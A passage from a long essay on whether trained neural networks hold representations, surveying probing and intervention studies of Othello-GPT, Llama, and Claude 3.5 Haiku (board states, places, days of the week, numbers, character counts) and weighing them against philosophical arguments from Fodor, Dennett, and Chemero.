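Z is the property, h is the activation, and L is the probe's average loss in bits, which is high if the probe often gives the right answer a low probability. If a square is equally likely to be black, white or empty, the entropy H(Z) is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. A probe with an average loss of 0.1 bits would show that the activations carry at least 1.58 − 0.1 = 1.48 bits about the square. A probe with a high loss shows very little, because another probe might do better.

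The linear probes did badly on Othello-GPT. At the best layer they got 20.4% of squares wrong, not much better than the 26.7% for the untrained network. Always answering "empty" would get 47% wrong, but the untrained network does better than that because even random weights pass on some information about which moves the players have made. Li and colleagues then tried a nonlinear probe, which has an extra layer of units between the activation and the answer. Its error rate fell to 1.7% on the trained network but stayed above 25% on the untrained one. They concluded that the network represented the board in an essentially nonlinear way.

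In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that earlier linear probes had failed because researchers had trained them to classify discs as black or white. The network instead codes each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. A linear probe trained to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" got 99.6% of them right at the best layer, while one trained on black, white and empty got no more than 75%.

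A little algebra explains the difference. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when m and t are equal and white when they differ. A linear probe that reads m and t computes a score am + bt + c, where a, b and c are fixed numbers, and classifies the disc as black if the score is positive. The two black cases score a + b + c and −a − b + c, and the two white cases score a − b + c and −a + b + c. Each pair adds up to 2c. No such probe can get all four cases right, because 2c would have to be positive for the black pair and zero or negative for the white pair.

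The network's encoding makes sense in hindsight, because the rules of Othello are the same for both players. Nanda and colleagues took the case as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. The case is also a reason not to conclude much from a failed probe, since the information may be there in a form nobody has thought to look for.

The finding doesn't seem to be limited to one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that the models learned similar features of the board, and that a method not trained on labelled boards could match these features to the actual board with up to 99% accuracy. They consider this much stronger evidence than the earlier experiments. It does strengthen the case that such networks encode the layout of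 the board, but it doesn't show what they do with that information.

### Does the network use it?

The list of moves in an Othello game determines the board, so the input already contains all the information about the board. It is therefore not so impressive that the activations still contain it. We also need to know whether the later layers use it.

Harding proposes removing the information from an activation, leaving everything else unchanged, and checking whether the network does worse. Suppose a probe gives a board square a 98% chance of being "mine" and a 1% chance each of being "yours" or "empty". The entropy of this distribution is about 0.16 bits. If an edit to the activation makes all three options equally likely, the entropy rises to 1.58 bits, and this probe can no longer recover the information.

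Harding discusses two difficulties with this test. The first is that nobody knows how the later layers use the activation, so they might still have access to information that one probe can no longer find. Harding therefore requires the edit to reduce the information according to every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for the later layers. If those layers were linear, only linear probes would count. Which probes qualify in general is an open problem. The second difficulty is that the same activation values carry information about many properties. An edit meant for one square could also alter information about neighbouring squares, and the network might do worse because of that.

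Li and colleagues replaced information in the network by adjusting the activation in small steps until the nonlinear probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour. They did this for 1,000 positions that can occur in a legal game and 1,000 that can't. If the altered board had eight legal moves, for example, they took the network's eight most probable moves and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 for the possible positions and from 2.59 to 0.06 for the impossible ones. Without it, the predictions still fitted the old board. The results for the impossible positions are especially good evidence, because no game in the training data could have shown the network which moves were legal there.

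The edits worked best when Li and colleagues repeated them at several layers. In one example, they changed a disc at the fifth layer and the next layer changed it back, much as a landmark corrects a fly's internal compass. Later layers also receive information from earlier moves, which the edit had not changed.

Nanda and colleagues could make the same change with simple addition:

x′ = x + αd

The vector d is the direction the probe found for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on one square, and α sets how far to push along it. Adding the scaled vector at each layer reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10 when the edit changed a disc's owner, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when it erased a disc.

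Replacing information can show more than removing it, which may show only that the information mattered, as with the interrupted bursts in the rat's hippocampus. If a researcher edits the part of Othello-GPT's activation that seems to encode one disc, and the network then predicts the moves that would be legal with that disc changed, she has good evidence that the network uses that part to stand for the disc.

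### Can the activations be wrong?

Harding illustrates Misrepresentation with a made-up mistake by BERT, an early language model, on a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical. BERT wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suspects that it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. She could test this by using a probe to read the word's part of speech from the activation. If the probe classifies the word as a verb, she can edit the activation so that the probe classifies it as a noun. If BERT then accepts the sentence, she has reason to say that it misrepresented the word and that this caused the mistake. If BERT still rejects the sentence, something else probably caused the mistake.

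This test is useful because a network's failures are often what we most want to explain, and the test uses the idea of error to explain them. A mismatch between a probe's output and the facts doesn't show that the network has made an error, because the probe may be inaccurate.

Researchers edit Othello-GPT's activations to make it misrepresent the board deliberately. Suppose the moves so far have left a white disc on E6, and a researcher changes the activation to match a black disc. The network then predicts moves that would be legal if the disc were black. The fly made the same kind of mistake when researchers moved its compass.

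A harder test would use mistakes that researchers didn't induce. When Othello-GPT predicts an illegal move, they could check whether the probe reports a wrong board, and whether correcting that board makes the predicted move legal. Results from late in the game would be harder to interpret, because Nanda and colleagues found that their probe became less accurate there, and that the network could still predict the legal moves in games where the probe never found a fully correct board. Either the probe was misreading the activations, or the network had a wrong board but predicted legal moves without relying on it.

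### One board or many local rules?

If Othello-GPT first works out the board and then uses it to find the legal moves, the correct board should appear at an earlier layer than the correct moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move, halfway through the game, the correct moves sometimes appeared first, and this became more common as the board filled up. Late in the game, few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, so the network may be able to use a shortcut, such as checking whether an empty square has the player's discs around it. Yet editing the network's representation of the board still worked in the second half of the game, reducing the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network therefore seems to have more than one way to find a legal move.

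According to *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026), work published in 2024 by jylin04 and others showed that Othello-GPT's model of the world is fragmented. The network seems to rely on many local rules rather than one general method for updating the board. To take an invented example, one rule might assign B4 to a player who has just moved to A4 if the opponent had a disc on B4 and the player has one on C4. Other rules would cover other lines of squares. A large enough collection of rules would give the right board nearly all the time, but could fail on an unusual position that none of them covered.

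*Verification of the Implicit World Model* warns that probes may wrongly suggest that a network's world model is sound. A probe for the board only shows the result of the network's computation, so it can't distinguish a general method from a patchwork of narrower ones. Newer work therefore also compares a network's outputs with the formal rules of its world. This paper does so with adversarial sequences, inputs chosen to expose mistakes.

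The 2024 work doesn't overturn the finding that Othello-GPT has directions that correspond to squares, and that changing these directions changes its moves in the right way. A network can build a usable representation of the board from many separate local rules. But the local rules are a reason to doubt that the network has learned the rules of Othello, and probes and edits for single squares can't remove that doubt.

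### Places and dates in a language model

It is harder to run these tests on a model trained on ordinary text, because no short set of rules specifies what it ought to do after an edit. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a map of the world from the Llama-2 models, which Meta had released that year. They ran the names of 39,585 places through each model, recorded the activations, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude by minimising:

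‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

Y contains the true coordinates, A the activations and W the probe's weights. The first term is the probe's squared error. The second penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the training data. λ sets the size of the penalty.

For the largest model, the probe's R² on new places was 0.91, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A nonlinear probe did only slightly better, at 0.93. Places within New York City were much harder, with an R² of 0.36. Other probes predicted when historical figures had died and when songs, films and books had come out.

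Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out that a probe could read latitude from a network that doesn't represent latitude. Suppose the network had one feature for being in Norway and another for being in Spain. A probe could multiply the first by 65 and the second by 40 and get roughly the right latitude for every town in both countries. The network would represent only countries, and the probe would supply their latitudes.

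To test whether the model had learned the features itself, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the probe's training data. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places that the probe put closer to the correct location than it put the place itself, so guessing would score 0.5. For the largest model, the average error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when a place's country was left out. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction from the others but not in the right spot. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model had learned the features, and noted that the model might have a hierarchy of regions that don't follow national borders.

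They also acknowledged that a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses what the probe finds. So they looked for single neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe's, and changed some of them in the smallest model. Holding one "time neuron" at different values changed the decade the model predicted after prompts saying that a certain song, film or book "was written in 19". Switching off a "space neuron" made some predictions worse. For one such neuron, the worst affected included "Europe" after a phrase like "one of the oldest cities in".

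The experiment with dates is fair evidence that the model uses something that stands for time. The evidence for a map is weaker, because a neuron for "in Europe" would explain the lost predictions just as well as a neuron that tracks longitude. A test equivalent to changing a disc in Othello-GPT would be to give Lisbon the coordinates of Oslo, then ask the model about Lisbon's climate, neighbours and distance from Stockholm. If all the answers changed to suit the new location, the model would be using the coordinates as coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture, "but do not show", that their features support a fuller model of the world. By Harding's criteria, the paper makes a strong case for Information about places and only a partial one for Use.

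### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe is itself a trained model, so it may learn to do the task that researchers hope to find in the network. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured the extent of this problem for probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an earlier language model. They invented a control task that randomly assigns each word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels. "Dog", for example, might be labelled 17 wherever it occurs. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

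| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Hewitt and Liang call the difference selectivity. All three probes predict parts of speech almost equally well, but the large nonlinear one predicts meaningless labels nearly as well. Its 97.3% accuracy on parts of speech is therefore poor evidence that ELMo had sorted words into nouns and verbs. Considering selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second, perhaps because individual words are easier to identify from the first.

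*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need baselines but objects to using the control task as one. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. The ideal model for the control task just memorises each word's label, so the task isn't much like natural language. If this is right, selectivity partly measures how different the two tasks are, so it isn't an exact measure of what a network represents.

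Both papers show that a powerful probe's accuracy doesn't measure how much of the work was done by the network rather than the probe, but neither shows that the information is missing from ELMo. The nonlinear probe in the Othello study was powerful enough to raise the same worry, but the result holds up well because the probe failed on the untrained network. It therefore couldn't have been working out the board from whatever trace of the moves random weights preserve.

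### Interpretable features in untrained networks

A researcher has to decide in advance what a probe should detect. Many researchers now look for features with sparse autoencoders, which don't require them to specify the features first. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to reconstruct each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Researchers then give a language model passages in which an entry is active, and it generates a description of the entry, such as "words about sailing". They score the description by how well a language model can use it to predict which words activate the entry. They often treat high scores as a sign that they have found the network's own features.

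Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this method to Pythia language models after replacing their weights with random numbers. Although these randomized networks can't do anything useful with text, in many settings their features scored about as well as those of the trained models. The difference was clearer in the smallest models than in the largest. As a further control, they gave the trained model a new random vector every time a word occurred, so that nothing linked one occurrence of "boat" to the next. The scores then fell almost to chance.

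That control suggests that the other scores come from features that respond to particular words. A random network still receives the same vector each time it reads "boat", so some direction in its activations may well be active for "boat" and little else. The description "the word 'boat'" is then accurate and scores highly. Heap and colleagues found that features in the random networks mostly responded to one word or a few, at every layer. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as we would expect if they stood for something more abstract.

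Trained networks may well have features that random ones lack, but a high average score isn't evidence of such features. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely running the method on a random network, and also measuring how abstract the features are. Even a feature that passed both checks would meet only the first of Harding's criteria until someone changed it and observed the effect.

### Mappings that fit anything

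Interventions can mislead too. Researchers often use causal abstraction to try to show that a network carries out a particular algorithm. They propose a mapping from the network's activations to the algorithm's steps, then test it by swapping activations between inputs.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it adds the first two and then the third. Her mapping identifies the part of the activation that is supposed to hold the first sum. She runs the network on 2 + 3 + 4 and on 6 + 1 + 4. In the first run, she then replaces that part, which should stand for 5, with the same part from the second run, which should stand for 7. If she is right, the network should answer 11 instead of 9. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such exchanges that give the predicted answer.

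Sutter and others argue in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that this test becomes uninformative if the mapping can be any function. With nonlinear mappings, they reached over 80% accuracy on networks with random weights, which had learned no algorithm. A flexible enough mapping can supply the structure that the network lacks, just as a long enough codebook can turn any string of letters into *Hamlet*.

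Most researchers avoid the problem by assuming that networks encode information linearly, which keeps the mapping simple. But then they could miss anything a network encodes non-linearly. If they allow every kind of mapping, they will find whatever they look for. Sutter and others call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Because of it, a successful exchange is convincing only to the extent that the limits on the mapping are.

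The dilemma is less of a problem for the Othello experiments than for someone who searches through many complicated mappings and reports the one that works. The researchers trained their probes to report the state of the board, not to make edits succeed, so the edits could easily have failed to produce the right moves. Nanda and colleagues' intervention is also about as simple as possible, since it only adds a fixed direction to the network's activations.

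### Good directions from an incoherent map

A network can also predict well without having a consistent model of what it is predicting. Vafa and others tested for this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), using maps, games and logic puzzles. Their tests apply to any world with a finite number of states and rules for moving between them, such as a city where a taxi is always at some junction and can turn only into certain streets.

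If a network has a coherent model of a city, it should treat two routes that end at the same junction alike, because the same streets are available next. It should also distinguish two routes that end at different junctions if a turn is possible at one but not the other. Vafa and others found that networks could give good directions for taxi rides while having an incoherent model of the streets. Because of this incoherence, the networks handled detours badly.

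This is a problem for anyone who infers a world model from success at a task. A taxi model may still have activations that represent its position on ordinary routes, and an intervention could confirm that it uses them. The result counts against the further claim that these activations belong to a single map that the model could use, as one could use a paper street map, to plan a new route around a closed street without extra training.

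Ordinary tests of behaviour can miss such faults because they usually examine a model on one fixed task. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), a later paper by Vafa and others, therefore proposes testing how a model learns new tasks. Its "inductive bias probe" repeatedly trains the model on small, artificial sets of examples and measures how it extends them to new cases. For instance, a researcher could train an Othello model on a few games, each labelled by whether Black has more discs, and then test it on other games. Two different lists of moves can lead to the same board. A model that had organised its knowledge around the board should tend to give both lists the same label, even if it had seen only one in training.

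## Are the representations found in networks continuous or discrete?

For each square, Othello-GPT has separate directions for "mine", "yours" and "empty", and a square can't be anything in between. Dates, numbers and distances, however, have values that come in an order. A network could give each value its own direction, like words in a list, or it could use a magnitude that varies with the value. Fodor and Rockwell disagree about the same choice in brains, but in networks researchers can check, and they began by looking for a separate direction for each value.

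### Activations as sums of features

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, describe the usual starting point, the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that each thing a language model represents has its own direction, and that an activation is a sum of a few of these:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

Here x is the activation, v₁ is the direction for the first feature and f₁ is how strongly that feature is active. For any given input, most features have a strength of zero.

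A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Suppose a layer has two dimensions and three features, "French", "polite" and "about food", with directions 120 degrees apart. A rude French sentence about trains gives the activation (1, 0). To read off a feature, a later layer multiplies the activation by that feature's direction, number by number, and adds the results. This gives 1 for "French" and −0.5 for each of the others, and a unit that turns negative numbers into zero removes the −0.5s. The scheme works only if few features are active at once. A polite French sentence about food activates all three features, and their directions add up to zero, so the later layer can't detect any of them.

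A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the features from the activations. Its training minimises:

‖x − D·ReLU(Ex)‖² + λ‖ReLU(Ex)‖₀

The table of weights E turns an activation into a long list of strengths, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. The dictionary D contains one direction per feature. Multiplying D by the strengths rebuilds the activation, and the first term is the error in the result. The second term counts the active features, and λ sets how much each one adds to the total. In practice, researchers replace the count with a smoother penalty that can be reduced gradually during training. For a French recipe, the output might be "French, 0.9" and "cooking, 0.7", with thousands of zeros.

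A dictionary of features looks a lot like a vocabulary, because its entries are separate and the network can reuse each one in many combinations, as Fodor thought the mind reuses its symbols. But unlike a word, which is either in a sentence or not, a feature can be weakly or strongly active. The activation is also a sum of features, and a sum has no order. If the only features are "Mary", "John" and "loves", then "Mary loves John" and "John loves Mary" give exactly the same activation. The dictionary therefore has no grammar, so it is at most half of a language of thought.

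### Is everything a feature?

Researchers have found many directions that stand for something, and pushing along them changes a network's behaviour. The strong feature hypothesis goes further, claiming that a network computes only with such directions and that each has a single meaning a person could understand. If both claims are true, a long enough dictionary of directions would describe the network completely. But the first could be true without the second, because a network might compute only with directions that mean nothing to us.

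It is hard to decide what counts as a single meaning. "Greyhound" could be a feature of its own or a combination of "dog" and something else. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes with three colour features and three shape features. A dictionary with nine entries could instead list every combination, such as "red circle" and "blue square". The sparsity penalty would favour this, since each object would then need one active entry instead of two. A large enough dictionary could have an entry for every example in its training data, and it would explain nothing about how the network works.

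A feature may also have a role that makes sense only within the computation. For example, a network that repeats a step several times might use a direction to track how many repetitions remain. Someone reading the texts that activate this direction would probably find no pattern in them.

Daniel Dennett's essay *Styles of Mental Representation* raises a deeper objection, that a system can have knowledge it doesn't store as an explicit item. A chess program may prefer one move to another because it searched thousands of continuations and the first move did better. It has a state for the decision but need not have one for the reason. Not every rule can be explicit, either. If a program could move a knight correctly only by consulting an inner statement of the rule, it would need another rule for applying that statement, and so on. Some part of the program has to produce legal knight moves without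 consulting a rule.

This regress seems decisive against the idea that everything a network knows is a feature, though it doesn't show how much of that knowledge is tacit. A defender could also save the hypothesis by defining "feature" so loosely that nothing could refute it. A clearer test is whether networks use structures that don't break down into separate directions.

### Days of the week on a circle

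Engels and colleagues looked for such structures in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They trained sparse autoencoders or used existing ones, grouped the dictionary entries whose directions were similar, and examined what each group jointly represented. In one group, the days of the week lay in order around a circle, and in another, the months did. They call such a circle a single two-dimensional feature because it doesn't split into two features that vary independently or that never occur together. On this view, an activation can still be a sum, but some of its terms are points in a plane.

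A sparse autoencoder tends to hide the circle of days because it is trained to use few active entries. Most points on the circle need two coordinates, and so two active entries, whereas a dictionary with one direction per day needs only one. The researcher then sees seven separate entries, and only the angles between their directions show that Wednesday lies between Tuesday and Thursday. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish two ways of capturing a curve. A small group of entries can span the whole curve, or many entries can each cover one stretch.

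A circle would be a convenient place to do calendar sums. Put Monday at 0 degrees and space the seven days evenly, about 51.4 degrees apart. Wednesday is then at about 103 degrees. To find the day four days later, turn by another 206 degrees, which gives about 309 degrees, the position of Sunday. With a for Wednesday's angle and b for the turn, the coordinates of the answer are:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b ≈ 0.20 + 0.42 = 0.62

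sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b ≈ −0.88 + 0.10 = −0.78

One day after Sunday, the angle reaches 360 degrees, which is Monday again, so the week starts over without any extra rule. Like a ticking clock, this code is analog even though days are discrete, because the angle grows with the number of days since Monday.

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circle by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. GPT-2 got only 8, although it has the circle too, so having the circle is not enough to do the task. In the two better models, the researchers moved one day's point on the circle to another day's position and replaced the rest of the activation with an average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day.

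The model therefore uses the circle to identify which day the question is about. Seven points scattered at random would pass the same test if later layers could tell them apart, so to show that the model uses the *order* of the points, we need to know how it does the sum.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers below 100 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They found that the activation for a number fits a helix, a line combined with circles. The position along the line grows with the number, while the circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. To add two numbers, a model could add their angles on each circle separately, as in this example:

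| Circle repeats every | 37 | 25 | 62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° |
| 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° |
| 10 | 252° | 180° | 72° |
| 100 | 133° | 90° | 223° |

In each row, the first two angles add up to the third once we take away any full turn.

This format is partly like a column of 37 units and partly like the numeral "37". The line and the largest circle work like the column, since greater numbers are further along them. The circle that repeats every 10 works like the numeral's last digit. It puts 37 and 47 in the same place, so it can't show which is greater, but it distinguishes 37 from 38 much more sharply than the largest circle does.

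Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the models use the helix by running them on one sum and inserting the fitted helix for a different first number. With all four circles, this came close to the effect of inserting the real activation. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order didn't work, which is good evidence that the arrangement matters and that the result wasn't due only to a flexible fit. The helix did less well on other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so the models probably also represent numbers in other ways. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step that combines the two numbers' helices into the helix for the answer.

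### Six months after August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found more of that step in Llama 3.1 8B. To work out "six months after August", the model seems to treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and then convert 14 into February, rather than move half a turn around a circle of months.

The evidence comes from moving activations between prompts. When Feucht and colleagues moved the part that carried the answer to a question about months into an ordinary sum, the model gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases and never gave a month. (They counted answers that were too large by exactly 100 as correct, such as 114 for 14.) Moving the corresponding part of "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer February. When the model got a question about months wrong, it had often computed the right sum but failed to convert it into a month.

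The adding happens mostly in 28 units of one layer. When the researchers switched these off, accuracy on ordinary sums fell from 95% to 24%. The units form groups, and each group works out the sum on one circle. The circles have the same periods as those in the helix (2, 5, 10 and so on). The researchers couldn't reliably find the answer on the circle of days or months at this stage, but it appeared there several layers later.

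So the turn from Wednesday to Sunday correctly describes the geometry of the week, but this model doesn't find the answer that way. It rotates around the circles of ordinary base-10 arithmetic instead. Its code for the sum is still a good example of a model using an analog representation, but the case also shows that inferring a model's method from geometry alone can be misleading. The result covers only one model and questions that count forwards, and Feucht and colleagues didn't work out how the model converts 14 into February.

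### A ring or seven spokes?

The days of the week might be points on a continuous ring, in which case a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday should also mean something. Engels and colleagues found hints of this in Mistral 7B, where "very late on Monday" was slightly closer to Tuesday than "very early on Monday" was.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted a smooth curve through Llama 3.1 8B's average activations for the seven days of the week. When they moved an activation along this curve from Monday to Thursday, the model's most probable answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday. When they moved it in a straight line across the middle, the probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours.

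Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, argue that this smoothness appears only because Wurgaft and colleagues changed a late layer, close to the output. They moved activations around a similar curve at an early layer, in Llama 3.1 8B and two other models. The predictions hardly changed near each day's point on the curve and changed quickly between those points. The stable regions also stretched inwards and outwards from each point, like the spokes of a wheel.

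They then looked for anything that the gaps between days on the ring might represent. Adding a clock time moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, while neighbouring days are at least 44 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as much. After prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", pushing Wednesday halfway to the next day changed the predicted time by less than a minute and a half. An equally large push in a direction outside the ring changed it by an hour or more, so the model does represent the time of day, but not on the ring.

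This is strong evidence that the ring is not a continuous scale of time. It doesn't make the code for days symbolic, since the seven positions are still in calendar order, but it is now doubtful whether the network uses that order. Gupta and colleagues point out that correlations in the training text can produce a circular arrangement, so Tuesday might sit next to Wednesday merely because the two words occur in similar contexts. The gaps are also less surprising for days than they would be for colours or temperatures, because there is no day between Monday and Tuesday.

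Wurgaft and colleagues studied a continuous quantity, the position of a simulated car in a valley. They trained a small network to predict the next video frame of the car, and found that the network's activations formed a curve ordered by the car's position. When they moved an activation along the curve, the car in the decoded frames moved smoothly up the hill. When they moved it in a straight line between the same two points, the car blurred and then jumped to its destination.

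### Counting characters

The most detailed example of a continuous code in a large language model comes from predicting line breaks. Much of the text a model trains on has lines of limited width, so to predict a break, the model has to calculate how much room is left from a series of tokens of different lengths. For example, if a line can hold 50 characters and already has 42, there is room for a space and "tin" but not for a space and "aluminum".

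Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters so far in a line of text. They found ten features for this count, each active over a limited range. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters, and another from about 45 to 65. They then averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve that lay almost entirely within six dimensions, and the ten features marked positions along it. At most counts two features are active, and their relative strengths indicate where the count lies between their positions.

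A probe could read the count off a single straight line quite accurately (R² = 0.985), but the model doesn't store it that way. Keeping 150 counts distinct along one line would require either enormous activations or very small gaps. A curve through several dimensions can keep neighbouring counts apart while staying near the centre, and the model can also rotate it. Some attention heads, the components that compare the current position with earlier ones, rotate the curve so that each count lines up with a slightly greater line width. The match is therefore closest when the line is nearly full. This wouldn't work if the count and the width were single numbers, because their product would keep growing with the count instead of peaking near the edge. The model then compares the room left with the length of the word it is about to write.

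Gurnee and colleagues checked that the model uses the curve by replacing the average activation for 42 characters with the average for other counts. This changed whether the model broke the line. Removing the six dimensions seriously hurt performance only where the next token should have been a line break. They also found character strings, which they call visual illusions, that disrupt the counting. The count can therefore be wrong without anyone editing an activation, so it seems to meet all three of Harding's criteria.

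They regard the ten features and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing. Whether a representation is continuous or discrete was partly a question about description for Beer's simulated creatures too, but the counts and the days differ in a way that doesn't depend on the description. The model places other counts between the points marked by the ten features and acts on them, whereas Gupta and colleagues found nothing between Monday and Tuesday. Character counts are whole numbers, so they are discrete too, and the difference is whether the model uses the places in between.

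### Uncertainty as a place in a triangle

A network might also need to represent uncertainty. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), Adam Shai and others trained a network on symbols from a simple random process with hidden states. An ideal observer can't see which state the process is in, but can assign each state a probability. These probabilities add up to 1, so with three states, every possible belief is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state.

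Each new symbol moves the point. Suppose the observer starts in the middle, with a probability of one third on each state, and then sees a symbol that A produces 80% of the time and B and C each produce 10% of the time. Her new probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, close to corner A. The process may then change state, which moves the point part of the way back toward the middle. For the process Shai and others used, the points an observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. They predicted this pattern from the mathematics and found a flat projection of the network's activations that closely resembled it.

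The match is impressive because a fractal is unlikely to appear by accident, and the network had received only symbols. By Harding's criteria, though, it establishes Information but not Use. It may also not extend to ordinary language models. Gupta and colleagues gave their models sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves". If uncertainty worked as it does in the triangle, an even split should lie midway between the two days. Instead, the activations mostly stayed on the spoke of one day or the other and moved inwards, as if the model represented a single day with less confidence.

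### Who did what to whom

The counts, the sums and the car are good evidence that networks use analog codes for ordered quantities, as Rockwell would expect. They provide very little evidence about the kind of thought for which Fodor wanted symbols. A model that adds 37 and 25 doesn't have to keep track of which number came first, because the answer is the same either way. Subtraction would be a better test, since 7 − 4 and 4 − 7 differ. But Kantamneni and Tegmark always subtracted 23, so only one number varied, and Feucht and colleagues left out questions such as "four months before July".

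Language models clearly distinguish "Mary loves John" from "John loves Mary", so something in them must bind each person to a role. That mechanism could be like Smolensky's method or closer to a set of symbols, and a helical representation of numbers is compatible with both.

We also can't infer that brains use the same codes. Gurnee and colleagues compare their counting features to place cells, and the circle of days of the week resembles the ring in a fly's brain that tracks its heading. But the fly's bump of activity can settle at any point on its ring, while the days seem to occupy only seven points on their circle. The network also learned from text by people who already had calendars and numerals, whereas a fly has to find its heading without them.

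## Do the arguments against representations in brains apply to trained networks?

Radicals developed their arguments about animals, people and robots that move among the things they respond to. A language model doesn't do this, so an argument that works for a fielder may have a premise that isn't true of Llama. Chemero and several enactivists have published arguments about whether language models think or understand as people do, and philosophers have published others about whether a model's states refer to anything. The arguments from idleness and from continuous contact with the world extend what radicals have said about governors, robots and fielders.

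### Are representations idle in a network?

On Chemero's dynamical stance, a scientist can leave out representations once equations for how a system changes explain its behavior. Nobody has such equations for a whole brain, but engineers have them for every neural network they build. Llama 3.1 8B has about eight billion weights, and a computer needs roughly sixteen billion multiplications and additions to process one token. Carrying these out gives the model's output without assuming that an activation stands for anything. Representations therefore seem even less necessary for explaining a network than for explaining the governor.

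Chemero set two conditions for taking the stance, though. A large class of dynamical models must be intelligible without representations, and these models must include the best explanations of the phenomena. A network's equations meet the first condition only if carrying out a calculation counts as understanding it. An engineer can see from the governor's one-line equation why longer arms would settle at a wider angle, but she can't see from a model's sixteen billion operations why it answers "February". She can predict what the model would do with a different activation only by running it again with that activation.

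Sometimes a shorter dynamical account exists. In 2013 David Sussillo and Omri Barak trained a recurrent network to remember whether the last pulse on each of three inputs was positive or negative. They then searched its activation space for points where the activity would stay constant, and found eight stable ones, arranged like the corners of a cube, one for each combination of positive and negative pulses. These attractors explain how the memory lasts and why a small disturbance doesn't erase it. But a researcher has to mention pulses that have already ended to explain why the network is at one corner and not another, so each corner represents those pulses by Chemero's own definition.

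The second condition depends on whether representational hypotheses have predicted anything researchers wouldn't have expected from the raw numbers. Feucht and colleagues suspected that Llama answers questions about months by adding ordinary numbers. If so, the activation that stands for 14 in a sum should make the model answer "February" when inserted into a question about months, and it did. An activation in this model is a list of 4,096 numbers, which a researcher can change in endless ways. Nobody would pick that change, or expect it to produce the name of a month, just from looking at the list.

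The weights and activations entail the result, and a defender of Chemero could insist that a prediction requires nothing more. But Chemero expected more of the finger model, which he praised as a guide to discovery. By that standard, representational hypotheses about networks have done well. They can also turn out to be wrong, which would be hard to explain if they added nothing. For example, the hypothesis that the days of the week form a continuous scale of time gave reason to expect the gaps between days to mean something, but Gupta and colleagues found that they don't.

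A radical does better to accept the experiments but avoid the word "representation". She can say that adding a certain direction to Othello-GPT's activation makes it play as if the disc on E6 were black, which describes a cause and its effect without saying that the direction is *about* the disc. But she still has to mention a board that appears nowhere in the network's input, because otherwise the changes in its moves have nothing obvious in common. This is close to Egan's view that scientists need a representational gloss even though content has no causal power. The idleness argument therefore fails as a claim about how to explain networks, but someone who accepts this can still doubt that content is a further fact about networks.

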